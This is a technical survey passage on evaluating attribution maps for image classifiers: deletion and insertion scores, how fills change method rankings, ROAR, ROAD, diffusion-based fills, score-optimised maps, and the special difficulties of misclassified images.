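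## Removal tests: deleting and inserting pixels

If a classifier's score for "goldfish" depends on the orange body of the fish, hiding the body should lower the score more than hiding an equally large patch of water. Removal tests apply this idea to attribution maps by removing pixels in the order the map ranks them. Nobody has to mark the right region in advance, so a map that highlights the background can do well if the network relied on the background. This makes the tests attractive for wrong predictions. However, the results depend heavily on what replaces the removed pixels, and they are easy to misread when the image is misclassified.

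### From flipped pixels to replaced regions

The earliest test of this kind, pixel flipping, worked on images whose pixels had only two possible values, and switched the pixels from one value to the other. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended it to colour photographs. They divide each photograph into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and replace the squares with random colours, starting with the most important. If $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements and $f$ is the score of the predicted class, their measure is the area over the resulting curve, averaged over all images:

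$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle\sum_{k=0}^{L}\Big(f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\Big)\right\rangle$$

A large area means the score fell early. Samek and colleagues replaced 100 squares, or 15.7% of each image, and ran every test ten times to even out the effect of the random colours. They chose random colours so that a region would count as relevant if arbitrary replacements lowered the score, rather than only one particular replacement.

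On 5,040 ImageNet images, layer-wise relevance propagation had the largest area. Deconvolution, an older technique that projects a network's responses back onto the pixels, came second, and the plain gradient came last. Several of the researchers had helped develop the winning method, though they point out that the test does not rely on the principle behind it. On SUN397, a dataset of scenes, the gradient's order did less damage than a random order. Samek and colleagues suggest that the gradient serves a different purpose, showing which small changes would make the image more or less typical of the class.

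The area also depends on the network. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a smaller dataset, the area grew as the network became more accurate, even though the explanation method stayed the same. A larger area therefore does not always mean a better method.

### The deletion and insertion scores

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the two scores that have since become standard, deletion and insertion. The deletion test has four steps:

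1. Run the classifier on the intact image and record the probability of the target class.
2. Set the next $N$ pixels in the map's ranking to zero.
3. Run the classifier again and record the new probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no original pixels are left, then compute the area under the curve of probability against the share of pixels removed.

The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, most important first. If a test has $n$ steps and the recorded probabilities are $h_0, h_1, \dots, h_n$, the usual trapezoid rule gives the area

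$$A=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{h_{i-1}+h_i}{2}.$$

The following invented curves compare two maps of the same prediction in four steps.

| Share of pixels removed or inserted | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, map 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Deletion, map 2 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Insertion, map 1 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
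| Insertion, map 2 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.46 |

For map 1, the deletion score is $(0.65+0.30+0.15+0.05)/4\approx 0.29$. Map 1 is better on both tests because deleting its top quarter of pixels removes more of the probability, and inserting them restores more. All maps share the same two endpoints, so their scores can differ only because of the order in which pixels are deleted or inserted.

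Petsiuk and colleagues used two fills for practical reasons. Pixels inserted onto a plain canvas can form a shape that misleads the classifier, such as an oval patch that may look like a balloon. A blurred canvas avoids the sharp edges that create such shapes. But blurring works poorly for deletion, because a good classifier can infer the missing detail from the surroundings and from what remains in the blur. Samek and colleagues had found the same on SUN397, where blurring the most relevant squares hardly lowered the score, while replacing them with random colours lowered it quickly.

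Their own method, RISE, had the best scores on the ImageNet validation set. Lower is better for deletion and higher for insertion.

| Method | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Insertion, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

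All four methods have worse deletion scores but better insertion scores on ResNet-50 than on VGG-16. The simplest explanation is that ResNet-50 gives higher probabilities throughout, which raises both curves. Scores are therefore comparable only between methods applied to the same network.

The comparison has no random ranking as a reference point, and such a ranking can do surprisingly well. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* reports that on ImageNet, masking random pixels lowered VGG-16's score faster than masking pixels in Grad-CAM's order. Random maps are not good explanations, but removing random pixels leaves small holes all over the picture and probably spoils the texture everywhere, whereas Grad-CAM's order removes one compact area and leaves the rest intact. Samek and colleagues avoided much of this problem by replacing whole squares, even in their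 random order. Gevaert and colleagues also test a variant that removes about 100 segments of similar neighbouring pixels. They note that a method that finds a few highly disruptive pixels could do well when single pixels are removed but poorly when segments are.

Deletion and insertion are still widely used, as *Learn to Rank* (2026) notes, but the tests vary between papers. Englebert and colleagues used a blurred fill for both scores and changed 224 pixels at a time. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) keeps the original fills of zeros for deletion and blur for insertion. *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (2024) tracks the logit instead of the probability, to keep other classes from affecting the result. A deletion score may therefore mean something quite different from one paper to another.

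### Removing the least important pixels first, and other relatives

A deletion test can also remove the least important pixels first. If the map is good, the score should stay almost unchanged for a long time, so a larger area under the curve is better. Gevaert and colleagues point out that inserting the $k$ most important pixels of an image with $d$ pixels gives the same image as removing the $d-k$ least important ones. Insertion and least-important-first deletion therefore have the same area if both use the same fill and run to the end. They differ if the fills differ, as in the original version, or if the test stops early. Gevaert and colleagues stop after 15% of the pixels to limit the damage to the image, so their least-important-first test covers the bottom of the ranking and their insertion test covers the top.

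Samek and colleagues combined the two orders by measuring the gap between their curves. Englebert and colleagues proposed a similar summary, the insertion score minus the deletion score, which is high when a map does well on both tests. The single number is convenient, but it doesn't show which test a map failed.

Average drop is the percentage fall in the score when only the highlighted part of the image remains, so it resembles a single point on an insertion curve. Papers often report it with "increase in confidence", the share of images for which the highlighted part alone scores higher than the whole image. *Evaluation of Explanation Methods of AI* (Zhukov, Benois-Pineau and Giot, 2022) lists both, along with the criticism that the areas under the deletion and insertion curves depend only on how a map ranks the pixels. A map that gives one region 99% of the importance gets the same result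 as a map that gives it 51%, if both rank the pixels in the same order. Deletion correlation and insertion correlation address this by comparing the change in the score at each step with the importance the map gave to the pixels changed.

Sensitivity-n also uses the values of the map. It removes many random sets $T$ of $n$ pixels and calculates the correlation

$$r\Big(\sum_{i\in T}e_i,\;\;S_c(x)-S_c(x_{\setminus T})\Big),$$

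where $e_i$ is the map's value for pixel $i$ and $x_{\setminus T}$ is the image without the pixels in $T$. A correlation of 1 means that the map's values predict the falls in the logit exactly, up to scale and a constant. Since a large photograph has an enormous number of possible sets, Gevaert and colleagues also tried removing random segments, which are far fewer.

Infidelity extends the idea from removing pixels to changing them in any way. If $I$ is a random change subtracted from the image, the measure is the average squared error of the map's prediction:

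$$\mathbb E_I\Big[\big(\beta\,I^{\top}e-(S_c(x)-S_c(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

The factor $\beta$ rescales the map so that methods with larger numbers have no advantage, and the best value of the measure is zero. The changes might be noise over the whole image or the removal of random squares. Both measures test the whole map, whereas deletion hardly tests the rest of the map once the score has reached zero. Both still require choosing what replaces the original pixels.

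### How the fill can decide the winner

A linear score with two regions shows how much this choice matters. Let the score be $S(x)=3x_1+x_2$ and the image be $x=(0.1,\,1)$, which scores 1.3. Gradient times input gives the regions 0.3 and 1, so it ranks region 2 higher. The plain gradient gives them 3 and 1, so it ranks region 1 higher. The deletion test compares the two orders as follows.

| Fill | Score after removing only the first region | Score after removing only the second region | Score after removing both | Better order |
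|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 | second region first |
| −2 | −5.0 | −1.7 | −8.0 | first region first |

With a fill of 0, gradient times input wins, and with a fill of −2, the plain gradient wins. The score and the image are the same in both cases, and neither map contains an error. Removing region $i$ with fill $b$ lowers the score by

$$w_i\,(x_i-b),$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of the region. If $b$ is zero, this is gradient times input. If $b$ is a large negative number, the difference between the input values hardly matters and the weights decide the order. In this example the order changes at a fill of −0.35.

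Values such as −2 arise because programs commonly rescale images before passing them to the network, so that the average colour is about 0 and black is close to −2. Choosing between 0 and −2 therefore roughly means choosing between a grey patch and a black one.

The formula also shows that a method can gain an advantage if its reference image matches the fill. For the linear score, Integrated Gradients with a reference of −2 in both regions assigns them 6.3 and 3, exactly how much replacing each one lowers the score when the fill is −2. With a reference of 0, it would lose this test. RISE dims pixels towards zero, so the zero fill in Petsiuk and colleagues' deletion test may have favoured it. But this cannot fully explain its good results, because RISE also won the insertion test, which used blur.

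*A matter of attitude* (2023) found a similar effect in neural networks. If a pixel's gradient is positive, brightening the pixel should tend to raise the score and darkening it should tend to lower the score. The paper therefore ran deletion once with black and once with white. As expected, maps of negative gradients, which should do poorly with black, were better at disrupting the prediction with white.

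In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) give two general results for linear scores. First, they show that when removed regions are filled with zeros, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients with a zero reference, occlusion with zeros and RISE all rank the regions by $w_ix_i$, and that this order minimises the deletion score. A region removed early stays missing in all later steps, so its effect is counted many times. Removing the regions that cause the largest falls first therefore gives the smallest area under the deletion curve.

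In their second result, Picard and colleagues "remove" each value by adding a random amount between 0 and 1 to it. For a linear score, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient both return the weights $w_i$, and they state that this ranking is now the best. The proof contains a sign error. The noise averages 0.5, so it changes the score by $+0.5\,w_i$ on average. In the example above, adding noise raises the score by an average of 1.5 for the first region and only 0.5 for the second. Starting with the smallest weight therefore gives the lowest deletion curve, and this is the reverse of the gradient's order. The result would be right if the noise lowered the values by the same average amount in every region.

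The correction does not affect their main point. With a zero fill, the best order depends on the weights multiplied by the input, while with added noise it depends on the weights alone. So no single ranking is best for every fill, even when the network is a simple sum. In the linear case, the best order for deletion is also the best for insertion with the same fill, so both tests should be equally sensitive to the choice of fill.

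### Rankings of methods under different fills

Picard and colleagues then examined real networks. They applied over 15 attribution methods to a ResNet-50 and calculated deletion scores on more than 2,000 images from the ImageNet validation set. They repeated the test with a range of fills, and their paper lists eleven:

- plain colours: zero, the average colour of the dataset, its median colour, the average colour of the image, or a random colour
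- noise from a uniform or a normal distribution
- pixels shuffled across the whole image or within a small area
- versions of the image that scramble either the strength or the position of its wave patterns, which together make up the picture.

The deletion ranking of the methods varied greatly with the fill, while the insertion ranking varied much less. In a deletion test, a researcher could make a favoured method look good by choosing a suitable fill, and even an honest comparison might have had a different winner with another fill.

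Picard and colleagues argue against treating insertion as the more reliable test. They measured how unusual each altered image was for the network by comparing the network's internal response to it with the most similar response to a training image. On average, about 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images. Deletion showed the opposite pattern because its curve usually falls early, so most of the area under it comes from the first steps, when the picture is still largely intact.

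According to their explanation, insertion mainly rewards methods that restore something recognisable to the network in as few steps as possible. The test starts from an unfamiliar image that is nothing but fill, and these methods do well whichever fill is used. This would make the rankings stable without making them a good measure of faithfulness. The measurements fit this explanation, but they show where the score accumulates rather than why the methods keep their ranks. To test it directly, one would have to make the early insertion images less unusual and see whether the rankings became less stable.

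In a test on a vision transformer with nine fills and 6,000 explanations, deletion was as unstable as before, and insertion depended more on the fill than it had with ResNet-50. Picard and colleagues think the likely reasons are the network's design and the altered images used in its training.

Picard and colleagues calculated insertion minus deletion for 12 methods and ten fills on ResNet-50, and the ranking of the methods still depended on the fill. Earlier researchers had found this combined score more consistent, which Picard and colleagues attribute to a narrower choice of fills, none of which removed information very effectively.

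Part of the difficulty is that the fill itself can affect the network's prediction. Picard and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on images consisting entirely of fill, and for several of the fills it assigned a high probability to some class. Removing pixels can therefore take away evidence for one class while adding evidence for another. They propose computing a separate fill for each network.

### What the curves mean on misclassified images

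Samek et al. and Petsiuk et al. both track the predicted class. If that class is wrong, a low deletion score means that the map highlights pixels the wrong answer depended on, and a high insertion score shows that the top-ranked pixels can reproduce the mistake. Both results help explain why the wrong class scored so highly.

Even so, the scores for right and wrong predictions are not directly comparable. Classifiers are usually less confident when they are wrong, which changes the area under the curve regardless of the map's quality. A deletion curve that starts at 0.45 instead of 0.90 and falls in the same proportions has half the score. Lower confidence would therefore make the maps of wrong predictions seem better on deletion and worse on insertion. Gevaert and colleagues avoided this problem by using only correctly classified images, 256 from each dataset.

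Tracking the labelled class makes the effect stronger. Suppose the network gives this class a probability of 0.02. If removing pixels only lowers the probability, no map can have a deletion score above 0.02, so even a random map scores extremely well. *Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation* (2021) runs the insertion test on the labelled class and acknowledges that this is harder because the class may have a low probability. A peak in the middle of the insertion curve may then be its most informative part. If the probability rises to 0.60 after half of the pixels have returned and then drops to 0.02, the pixels added last probably suppressed the right answer.

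Dividing each curve by the intact image's score would put all the images on the same scale, but the ratios can be misleading when the scores are logits. *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* divides logits this way and notes that the resulting areas need not lie between 0 and 1. If the network assigns the labelled class a low probability, the logit may be close to zero, so that small changes produce huge ratios, or negative, so that a fall in the logit raises the ratio.

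A low deletion score for the wrong class also does not show that removing the highlighted pixels corrects the mistake. In the invented bagel example, region C supports "bagel" and "dough" equally, while region A supports the wrong answer, "bagel", more strongly. The probabilities of both classes are as follows.

| Regions removed | Probability of "bagel" | Probability of "dough" | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
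| None | 67% | 25% | bagel |
| C | 5% | 2% | bagel |
| A | 16% | 44% | dough |
| A and C | 0.3% | 0.7% | dough |

The deletion test gives a better (lower) score to the map that ranks C first, although removing C leaves the wrong answer as the top prediction. With region B removed last, the order C, A, B scores 0.13 and the order A, C, B scores 0.17. The first order eventually makes "dough" the top prediction, but with a probability of less than 1%, which hardly counts as recognising the dough.

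Tracking logits would not help here, because the "bagel" logit also falls more when C is deleted (by 5) than when A is deleted (by 3). Detecting a correction requires following the scores of both classes, or at least checking which class ranks first. Gevaert and colleagues introduced Minimal Subset Deletion, which does part of this by counting how many of the top-ranked pixels must be deleted before the prediction changes. They designed it because removing pixels may hardly affect the score of the predicted class while greatly raising that of another. On a misclassified image, however, the new prediction may also be wrong, so a change of prediction is weaker evidence than a change to the correct class.

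An experiment that switched off parts of the network instead of parts of the image shows how large the difference can be. In *Where do Models go Wrong?*, Levin, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) took every ImageNet validation image that a ResNet-50 misclassified and ranked the filters whose parameters had an unusually strong effect on the network's error relative to the labelled class. Switching off the 100 highest-ranked filters reduced confidence in the wrong class by up to 30%, compared with about 7% for random filters. But at most 12% of the images became correctly classified, with around 30 filters off. Confidence in the labelled class peaked with about 20 filters off and then declined, presumably because the network also needed some of the same filters to recognise that class.

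These figures show that confidence in a wrong answer can keep falling after the chance of a correction has peaked, but they do not measure how often removing pixels would correct a mistake. Switching off random filters also corrected the answer for some images, as did switching off the lowest-ranked ones. Some of the original mistakes were probably near ties that almost any disturbance could reverse, so a corrected answer is convincing evidence for a map only if removing other regions of the same size corrects the answer less often.

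## Unnatural test images and maps tuned to the score

A photograph with half its pixels blanked out is unlike anything in ImageNet. If the score for "goldfish" falls on such a picture, it may be because the fish is missing or because the network behaves erratically on unfamiliar images. Deletion and insertion scores mix these two effects. A researcher can also design a map to do well on these scores, and that map may reveal little about how the network reached its answer.

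### Retraining on altered images

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the first effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, which cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. But when they trained a new ResNet-50 on images damaged in the same way, it reached 63.53%. Most of the information about the objects had survived, so the unfamiliar look of the images must have caused most of the drop.

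Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), therefore retrains the network after each removal:

1. Make an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10% of pixels in each map's ranking with the average colour, and make further copies of the dataset with 30, 50, 70 and 90% replaced.
3. Train a new network from scratch on each copy, five times.
4. Compare the accuracy of the new networks. The lower it is, the better the maps.

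They first tried this on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the answer. They ranked those four last, which is the worst possible ranking. Accuracy fell early without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it stayed level until 75% of the inputs had been removed and only the informative ones were left.

On ImageNet and two smaller datasets, the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad did worse than the single maps it averages. Only two variants of SmoothGrad clearly beat the random ranking. One squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

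ROAR requires retraining the classifier many times. Hooker and colleagues compared 18 methods at five levels of removal with five runs each, which required 450 trainings for ImageNet alone. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) reports ROAR only for the small CIFAR-10 dataset, because even eight methods with three runs each would have required too many trainings on ImageNet.

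A deeper problem is that the maps explain the original network, not the retrained one. Suppose a classifier recognises goldfish only by their colour, and a faithful map ranks the orange pixels first. A network retrained without those pixels can learn to recognise the fins instead, so accuracy stays high and the map looks poor. Hooker and colleagues argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. They acknowledge that accuracy may not drop if other pixels carry the same information.

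Even a drop in accuracy is weaker evidence than this suggests. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives a proof with two pixels, one that determines the label and one that is noise. If a map ranks the noise pixel highest, ROAR removes it, and a new network can still predict the label from the other pixel. If a map always ranks the label pixel highest, whatever the network does, ROAR removes all information about the label, and the map gets the best possible score. So if a network relied on the noise, ROAR would score the map that ignores the network above the one that reveals this fault.

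### Blurred maps and negative scores

The shape of the removed area also matters. Song and colleagues compared two ways of removing half of each image at random on CUB-200, a dataset of birds, without using any information about the original network. A retrained network got 70.99% right when the removed half was scattered pixels and 28.15% right when it was a single rectangle.

They then blurred the attribution maps before running ROAR. Blurring a map cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR result, meaning lower accuracy after retraining, in 76 of 81 comparisons. The comparisons used CUB-200, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Blurring did not consistently help Grad-CAM, perhaps because its maps are already smooth. The experiments do not include ImageNet, but the same bias could affect any test that removes pixels in the order a map ranks them.

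Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, offer a reason why good methods can rank below random in ROAR. Pixels with negative scores come last in the ranking, so they remain even when 90% of the image has been removed. In a photograph labelled "kite", the remaining pixels overlapped the object and still revealed what it was. Region B of the invented bagel example shows how a useful region can get a negative score. It adds 1 to the "bagel" logit but 2 to the "dough" logit, so removing it raises the probability of "bagel" from 67% to 68%. A map of that probability therefore gives region B a negative score.

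Cai and colleagues therefore keep the top-ranked pixels, remove the others and look for high accuracy. They retrain only the network's final layer, using 10% of the training images and a tenth of the usual passes. This is about 100 times faster than full retraining and leaves most of the explained network unchanged. A companion test removes the pixels with the largest absolute scores first. The gap between the two accuracy curves measures how well a method separates relevant from irrelevant pixels.

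For an ImageNet ResNet-50, the gap was 2.8 for the plain gradient, 9.6 for SmoothGrad, 21.5 for Integrated Gradients and 30.1 for a version of Integrated Gradients averaged over noise. For Swin-T, a transformer, the gap was only 3.3 for Integrated Gradients but again 30.1 for the noise-averaged version. Cai and colleagues expected from theory that Integrated Gradients would win the smaller experiments, and they count its win there in favour of their tests. But in those experiments the reference image for Integrated Gradients is also the fill, and that match alone can favour a method.

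### Fills that are harder to notice

Retraining leaks information in another way. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the new network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. If a map traces a bird precisely, the blank pixels form the bird's silhouette, and the map scores worse than a vague one.

ROAD (Remove and Debias), which Rong and colleagues proposed in 2022, makes the holes harder to see. It blends the removed pixels with their surroundings and adds noise. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* applies it without retraining, removing the least important pixels from one copy of the image and the most important from another. If $x_k^{\text{least}}$ and $x_k^{\text{most}}$ are the copies after removal of a share $k$ of the pixels, the score is

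$$\text{ROAD}=\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k\in K}\Big(P_c(x_k^{\text{least}})-P_c(x_k^{\text{most}})\Big),$$

with $K$ containing 20, 40, 60 and 80%. A higher score is better. ROAD is much cheaper than ROAR and tests the original network, but it does not cure the preference for blurred maps. In the experiments by Song and colleagues, blurring improved the ROAD result in 78 of 81 comparisons.

Another remedy is to change the network instead of the fill. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) train networks to tolerate deletions, so that an image with a missing patch is no longer unfamiliar. This needs only one extra round of training per network, whereas ROAR needs several for every attribution method. However, the results then describe the adapted network, which may not make the mistake that someone wants to explain in the original.

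Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, generate the missing content with a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture in many small steps. Their test, FUD, works as follows:

1. Keep the top-ranked pixels and replace the rest with noise.
2. Let the diffusion model gradually turn the noise into natural-looking content, and restore the kept pixels after every step.
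3. In the last 5% of the steps, also push the picture away from the predicted class.
4. Record the classifier's confidence in that class, and repeat with fewer pixels kept.

In step 3, the direction of change for the generated pixels is

$$\nabla_x\log P(x)-\nabla_x\log P(y\mid x).$$

The first term makes the picture $x$ more natural, and the second lowers the classifier's confidence in the predicted class $y$. The second term starts late because the classifier's gradients carry little information while the picture is mostly noise. If a map is good, confidence should stay high even when few of the original pixels remain.

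Zhu and colleagues used an out-of-distribution detector to test whether the pictures were natural inputs for the network. A score of 1 means the detector always distinguishes altered images from real ones, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

| Test | Detector score, ResNet-50 | Detector score, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion and deletion | 0.897 | 0.878 |
| Hesse and colleagues | 0.802 | 0.833 |
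| Gevaert and colleagues | 0.769 | 0.668 |
| ROAD | 0.712 | 0.758 |
| FUD | 0.686 | 0.645 |

FUD has the best figures, but only by a small margin over ROAD on ResNet-50 and over the removal test of Gevaert and colleagues on the transformer, ViT-B/16. The figure for Hesse and colleagues is a poor measure of their remedy, because the detector compares the images with what an ordinary network has learned. FUD takes about four seconds per image at its usual setting, while filling pixels with zeros takes almost no time.

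The new test also changes the ranking of methods. On 1,000 random validation images, Iterative Search Attribution had the best insertion score of eleven methods but came tenth under FUD. A method related to Integrated Gradients rose from fifth to first. The network's confidence also fell more steadily under FUD as pixels disappeared. Zhu and colleagues take these results as signs of a more reliable test. Natural pictures and smooth curves are desirable, but they do not show that the method now ranked first is more faithful, because the comparison does not establish which pixels the network used.

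### When the fill restores the evidence

A generated fill can put back the evidence that the test is meant to remove. Picard and colleagues give the example of a husky on snow, which a network classifies by the snow. A faithful map ranks the snow first, so the test removes the snow. But the generator fills the gap based on what remains, a dog in a wintry landscape, and adds more snow. The score hardly falls, and the faithful map appears to have failed. If the test removes the dog instead, the generator may fill that area with snow too, which adds evidence. Such a fill works only if the network relies on the object rather than the background.

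This failure matters most for wrong predictions. If a network classifies a hammer as a shovel because of the lawn, a generator will probably replace the lawn with more grass. The test would then hide the kind of error that a map of the background could expose.

FUD addresses this problem by pushing the fill away from the predicted class. Zhu and colleagues included this push because earlier generated fills could accidentally add evidence for the class. But diffusion models usually set the broad layout of a picture early, so a push in the last 5% of the steps may change the texture of the snow without removing it. The push could also lower the score through changes that affect the classifier but mean nothing to people. Zhu and colleagues do not test the least important pixels separately because the push would amplify similar effects.

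The formula also discourages new evidence for only one class, not for the others. On the unbaked bagel, it would discourage new bagel features but not new dough features, which could also lower the probability of "bagel". Zhu and colleagues report seeing no features of other classes in their example pictures. A planted background cue would be a stronger check, since one could then see whether the fill restores the cue.

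Picard and colleagues avoid the problem with a fill that does not depend on the photograph. They measured how much each common fill lowered the network's logits and how unusual it made the images. They found that the fills that removed more information also produced stranger images. They argue that a good fill should leave the network with no usable information, which is different from looking empty to a person.

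They therefore search for an image that makes every input to the network's last layer zero. They fix the strengths $r$ of its wave patterns at the dataset's average, to keep the image fairly natural, and adjust only their positions $\varphi$:

$$\varphi^*=\arg\min_{\varphi}\big\|f_\ell\big(\mathcal F^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi})\big)\big\|^2$$

Here $\mathcal F^{-1}$ turns the wave patterns into an image, and $f_\ell$ is the network up to its last layer. The fill differs greatly between networks. It offered a better trade-off than the standard fills, and it does not depend on the photograph, so it cannot repaint the snow. But a patch of it still breaks up the scene, and the search may not find the best image. As with FUD, a more suitable fill does not by itself prove that the ranking of methods is more accurate.

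### Maps trained on deletion and insertion

The second weakness arises when maps are optimised for the score. *Learn to Rank*, from April 2026, trains a separate network, AHA, to produce maps with good deletion and insertion scores. Ordinary training cannot do this directly, because the scores depend on the order of the pixels, and a tiny change to a map usually leaves that order unchanged but occasionally swaps two pixels abruptly. AHA replaces the strict order with a soft one, in which a region can belong partly to the top group. Both scores then change smoothly with the map, so training can minimise the deletion score minus the insertion score.

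Without restrictions, such training could exploit tiny pixel patterns that disrupt the classifier. *Learn to Rank* describes several precautions. AHA ranks the squares of a grid rather than single pixels, the grid's size and position change at random, and a penalty discourages isolated peaks. Training for one classifier took about 4.5 hours on four graphics processors. Each map then takes 0.016 seconds, or about half a second with three optional steps of adjustment to the individual image.

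With those steps, AHA had the best deletion and insertion scores of the methods compared on the ViT-B/16 classifier. This is expected because AHA was trained on those scores, so the checks with other measures matter more. On 5,000 images, AHA without adjustment scored 0.555 on ROAD, and the next best method scored 0.543. It also outlined objects better than two of its three competitors, which suggests that its maps do not depend on meaningless pixel patterns. However, the classifier may not have used the objects that AHA outlined.

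Another experiment shows a limitation of learned maps. The researchers retrained the classifier on images in which every picture of sunglasses contained a small white circle, and it learned to use the circle. AHA had been trained on the original classifier, so its maps at first highlighted the usual features of sunglasses. Only the adjustment steps, which use the new classifier, moved the highlighting to the circle. Without those steps, an AHA map is a prediction about the classifier based on past examples, so it could miss an unusual reason for a particular mistake.

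### The same answer by a different route

Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, deliberately pushed the insertion score as high as they could. Their method, EQO, resembles Extremal Perturbation but looks for five masks of different sizes, each inside the next larger one. If $\alpha$ is a mask, $R$ a plain reference image and $A$ the number of pixels to keep, it minimises

$$-S_c\big(\alpha\odot x+(1-\alpha)\odot R\big)+\beta\,\Big|\sum_p\alpha_p-A\Big|.$$

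The first term rewards a high logit for the predicted class, and the second, with weight $\beta$, keeps the mask at the chosen size. The attribution map is the average of the five masks.

EQO won the insertion test easily, but its maps were scattered fragments. To find out whether the network still reached its answer in the usual way, Zhang and McMillan looked inside it. For each intact photograph, they switched off channels in a late layer one at a time, always choosing the one that lowered the score most, until the probability of the predicted class had halved. They then repeated the insertion test with those channels off and calculated

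$$\rho=\frac{\text{insertion score with the channels off}}{\text{normal insertion score}}.$$

A high $\rho$ means the classifier reaches the answer on the partly restored images without the channels that mattered for the whole photograph. Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting.

In another check, they replaced the photograph with a black image and let EQO search for a mask that produced a requested class. The table gives their results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. It shows ClipGrad, their remedy, in its strictest version.

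| Method | Insertion | Deletion | $\rho$ | Success on a black image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EQO | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.822 | 97.1% |
| EQO with ClipGrad | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.422 | 0.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.433 | not tested |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.382 | not tested |

Switching off the same number of random channels hardly changed the insertion scores, so the low values of $\rho$ for Grad-CAM and RISE reflect the importance of the chosen channels. EQO kept 82% of its score without those channels. It also succeeded on black images, which contain no evidence for any class, so the classifier must have been responding to the pattern of the mask itself.

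ClipGrad discards any part of a gradient that would move a value inside the network further from its value on the intact photograph. ClipGrad removed most of EQO's advantage on insertion, but also nearly all signs of rerouting. EQO had the worst deletion score in this comparison too, so reporting both scores would have given readers some warning.

The measure $\rho$ has no threshold that separates faithful maps from unfaithful ones, and switching channels off can itself put the network into an unnatural state. In a small vision transformer, where Zhang and McMillan hid image patches instead of channels, EQO scored 0.453, slightly lower than two established methods. The black-image test still exposed it, with a success rate of 99.5%. Zhang and McMillan also suggest that more natural fills such as ROAD may limit rerouting, but they did not test this.

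AHA includes precautions against this kind of exploit, so these findings do not discredit it. But its checks with ROAD and object outlines test only the output and the location of the map. Measuring $\rho$ for AHA would show whether its high-scoring regions work through the usual channels.

### Maps that contain almost nothing

Trivial maps can do well on some scores. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, from May 2026, tested HalfCAM, a map that gives every pixel a value of 0.5 except for one at 0 and another at 1. On 1,000 random ImageNet images and four networks, HalfCAM did about as well as real methods on the average drop score and on ADCC, a combined score meant to catch such maps.

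ADCC is the harmonic mean of three quantities: one minus the average drop, one minus the map's average value, and the correlation between the map and a second map made from the masked image. HalfCAM does well on all three. Multiplying a photograph by 0.5 only darkens it, so the network usually still recognises the object. The map's average value is a moderate 0.5. The second map is identical to the first, because HalfCAM ignores the image. If darkening costs 10% of the score, ADCC is

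$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{0.9}+\frac{1}{0.5}+\frac{1}{1}}\approx 0.73,$$

although the map contains no information about the prediction.

ROAD gave HalfCAM a low score because almost all the pixels in its maps are tied, so removing the "most" important ones does not differ meaningfully from removing the "least" important. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* therefore proposes ARCC, which replaces average drop with ROAD in the formula for ADCC. On artificial pictures where only a geometric shape determined the class, ARCC agreed best with the known location of the evidence, and average drop agreed worst. ROAD and ARCC can reject an empty map, but this does not show that they are unaffected by the blurring that Song and colleagues describe.

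### Misclassified images

None of these studies reports how well its remedy works on misclassified images alone. Zhu and colleagues drew their 1,000 images at random, so some were probably misclassified, but they report only averages. Zhang and McMillan also explain the predicted class without separating right answers from wrong ones.

ROAR is poorly suited to evaluating explanations of errors. In Song and colleagues' procedure, the maps explain the predicted class, while accuracy depends on the labelled class. If a network classified a hammer as a shovel because of the lawn, a faithful map would rank the lawn first. Removing the lawn could make the hammer easier to recognise, which would raise the retrained network's accuracy and count against the map. The measure $\rho$ avoids this problem because it uses the channels behind whatever answer the network gave, so it could show whether a map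 of an error relies on the computation that produced the error.

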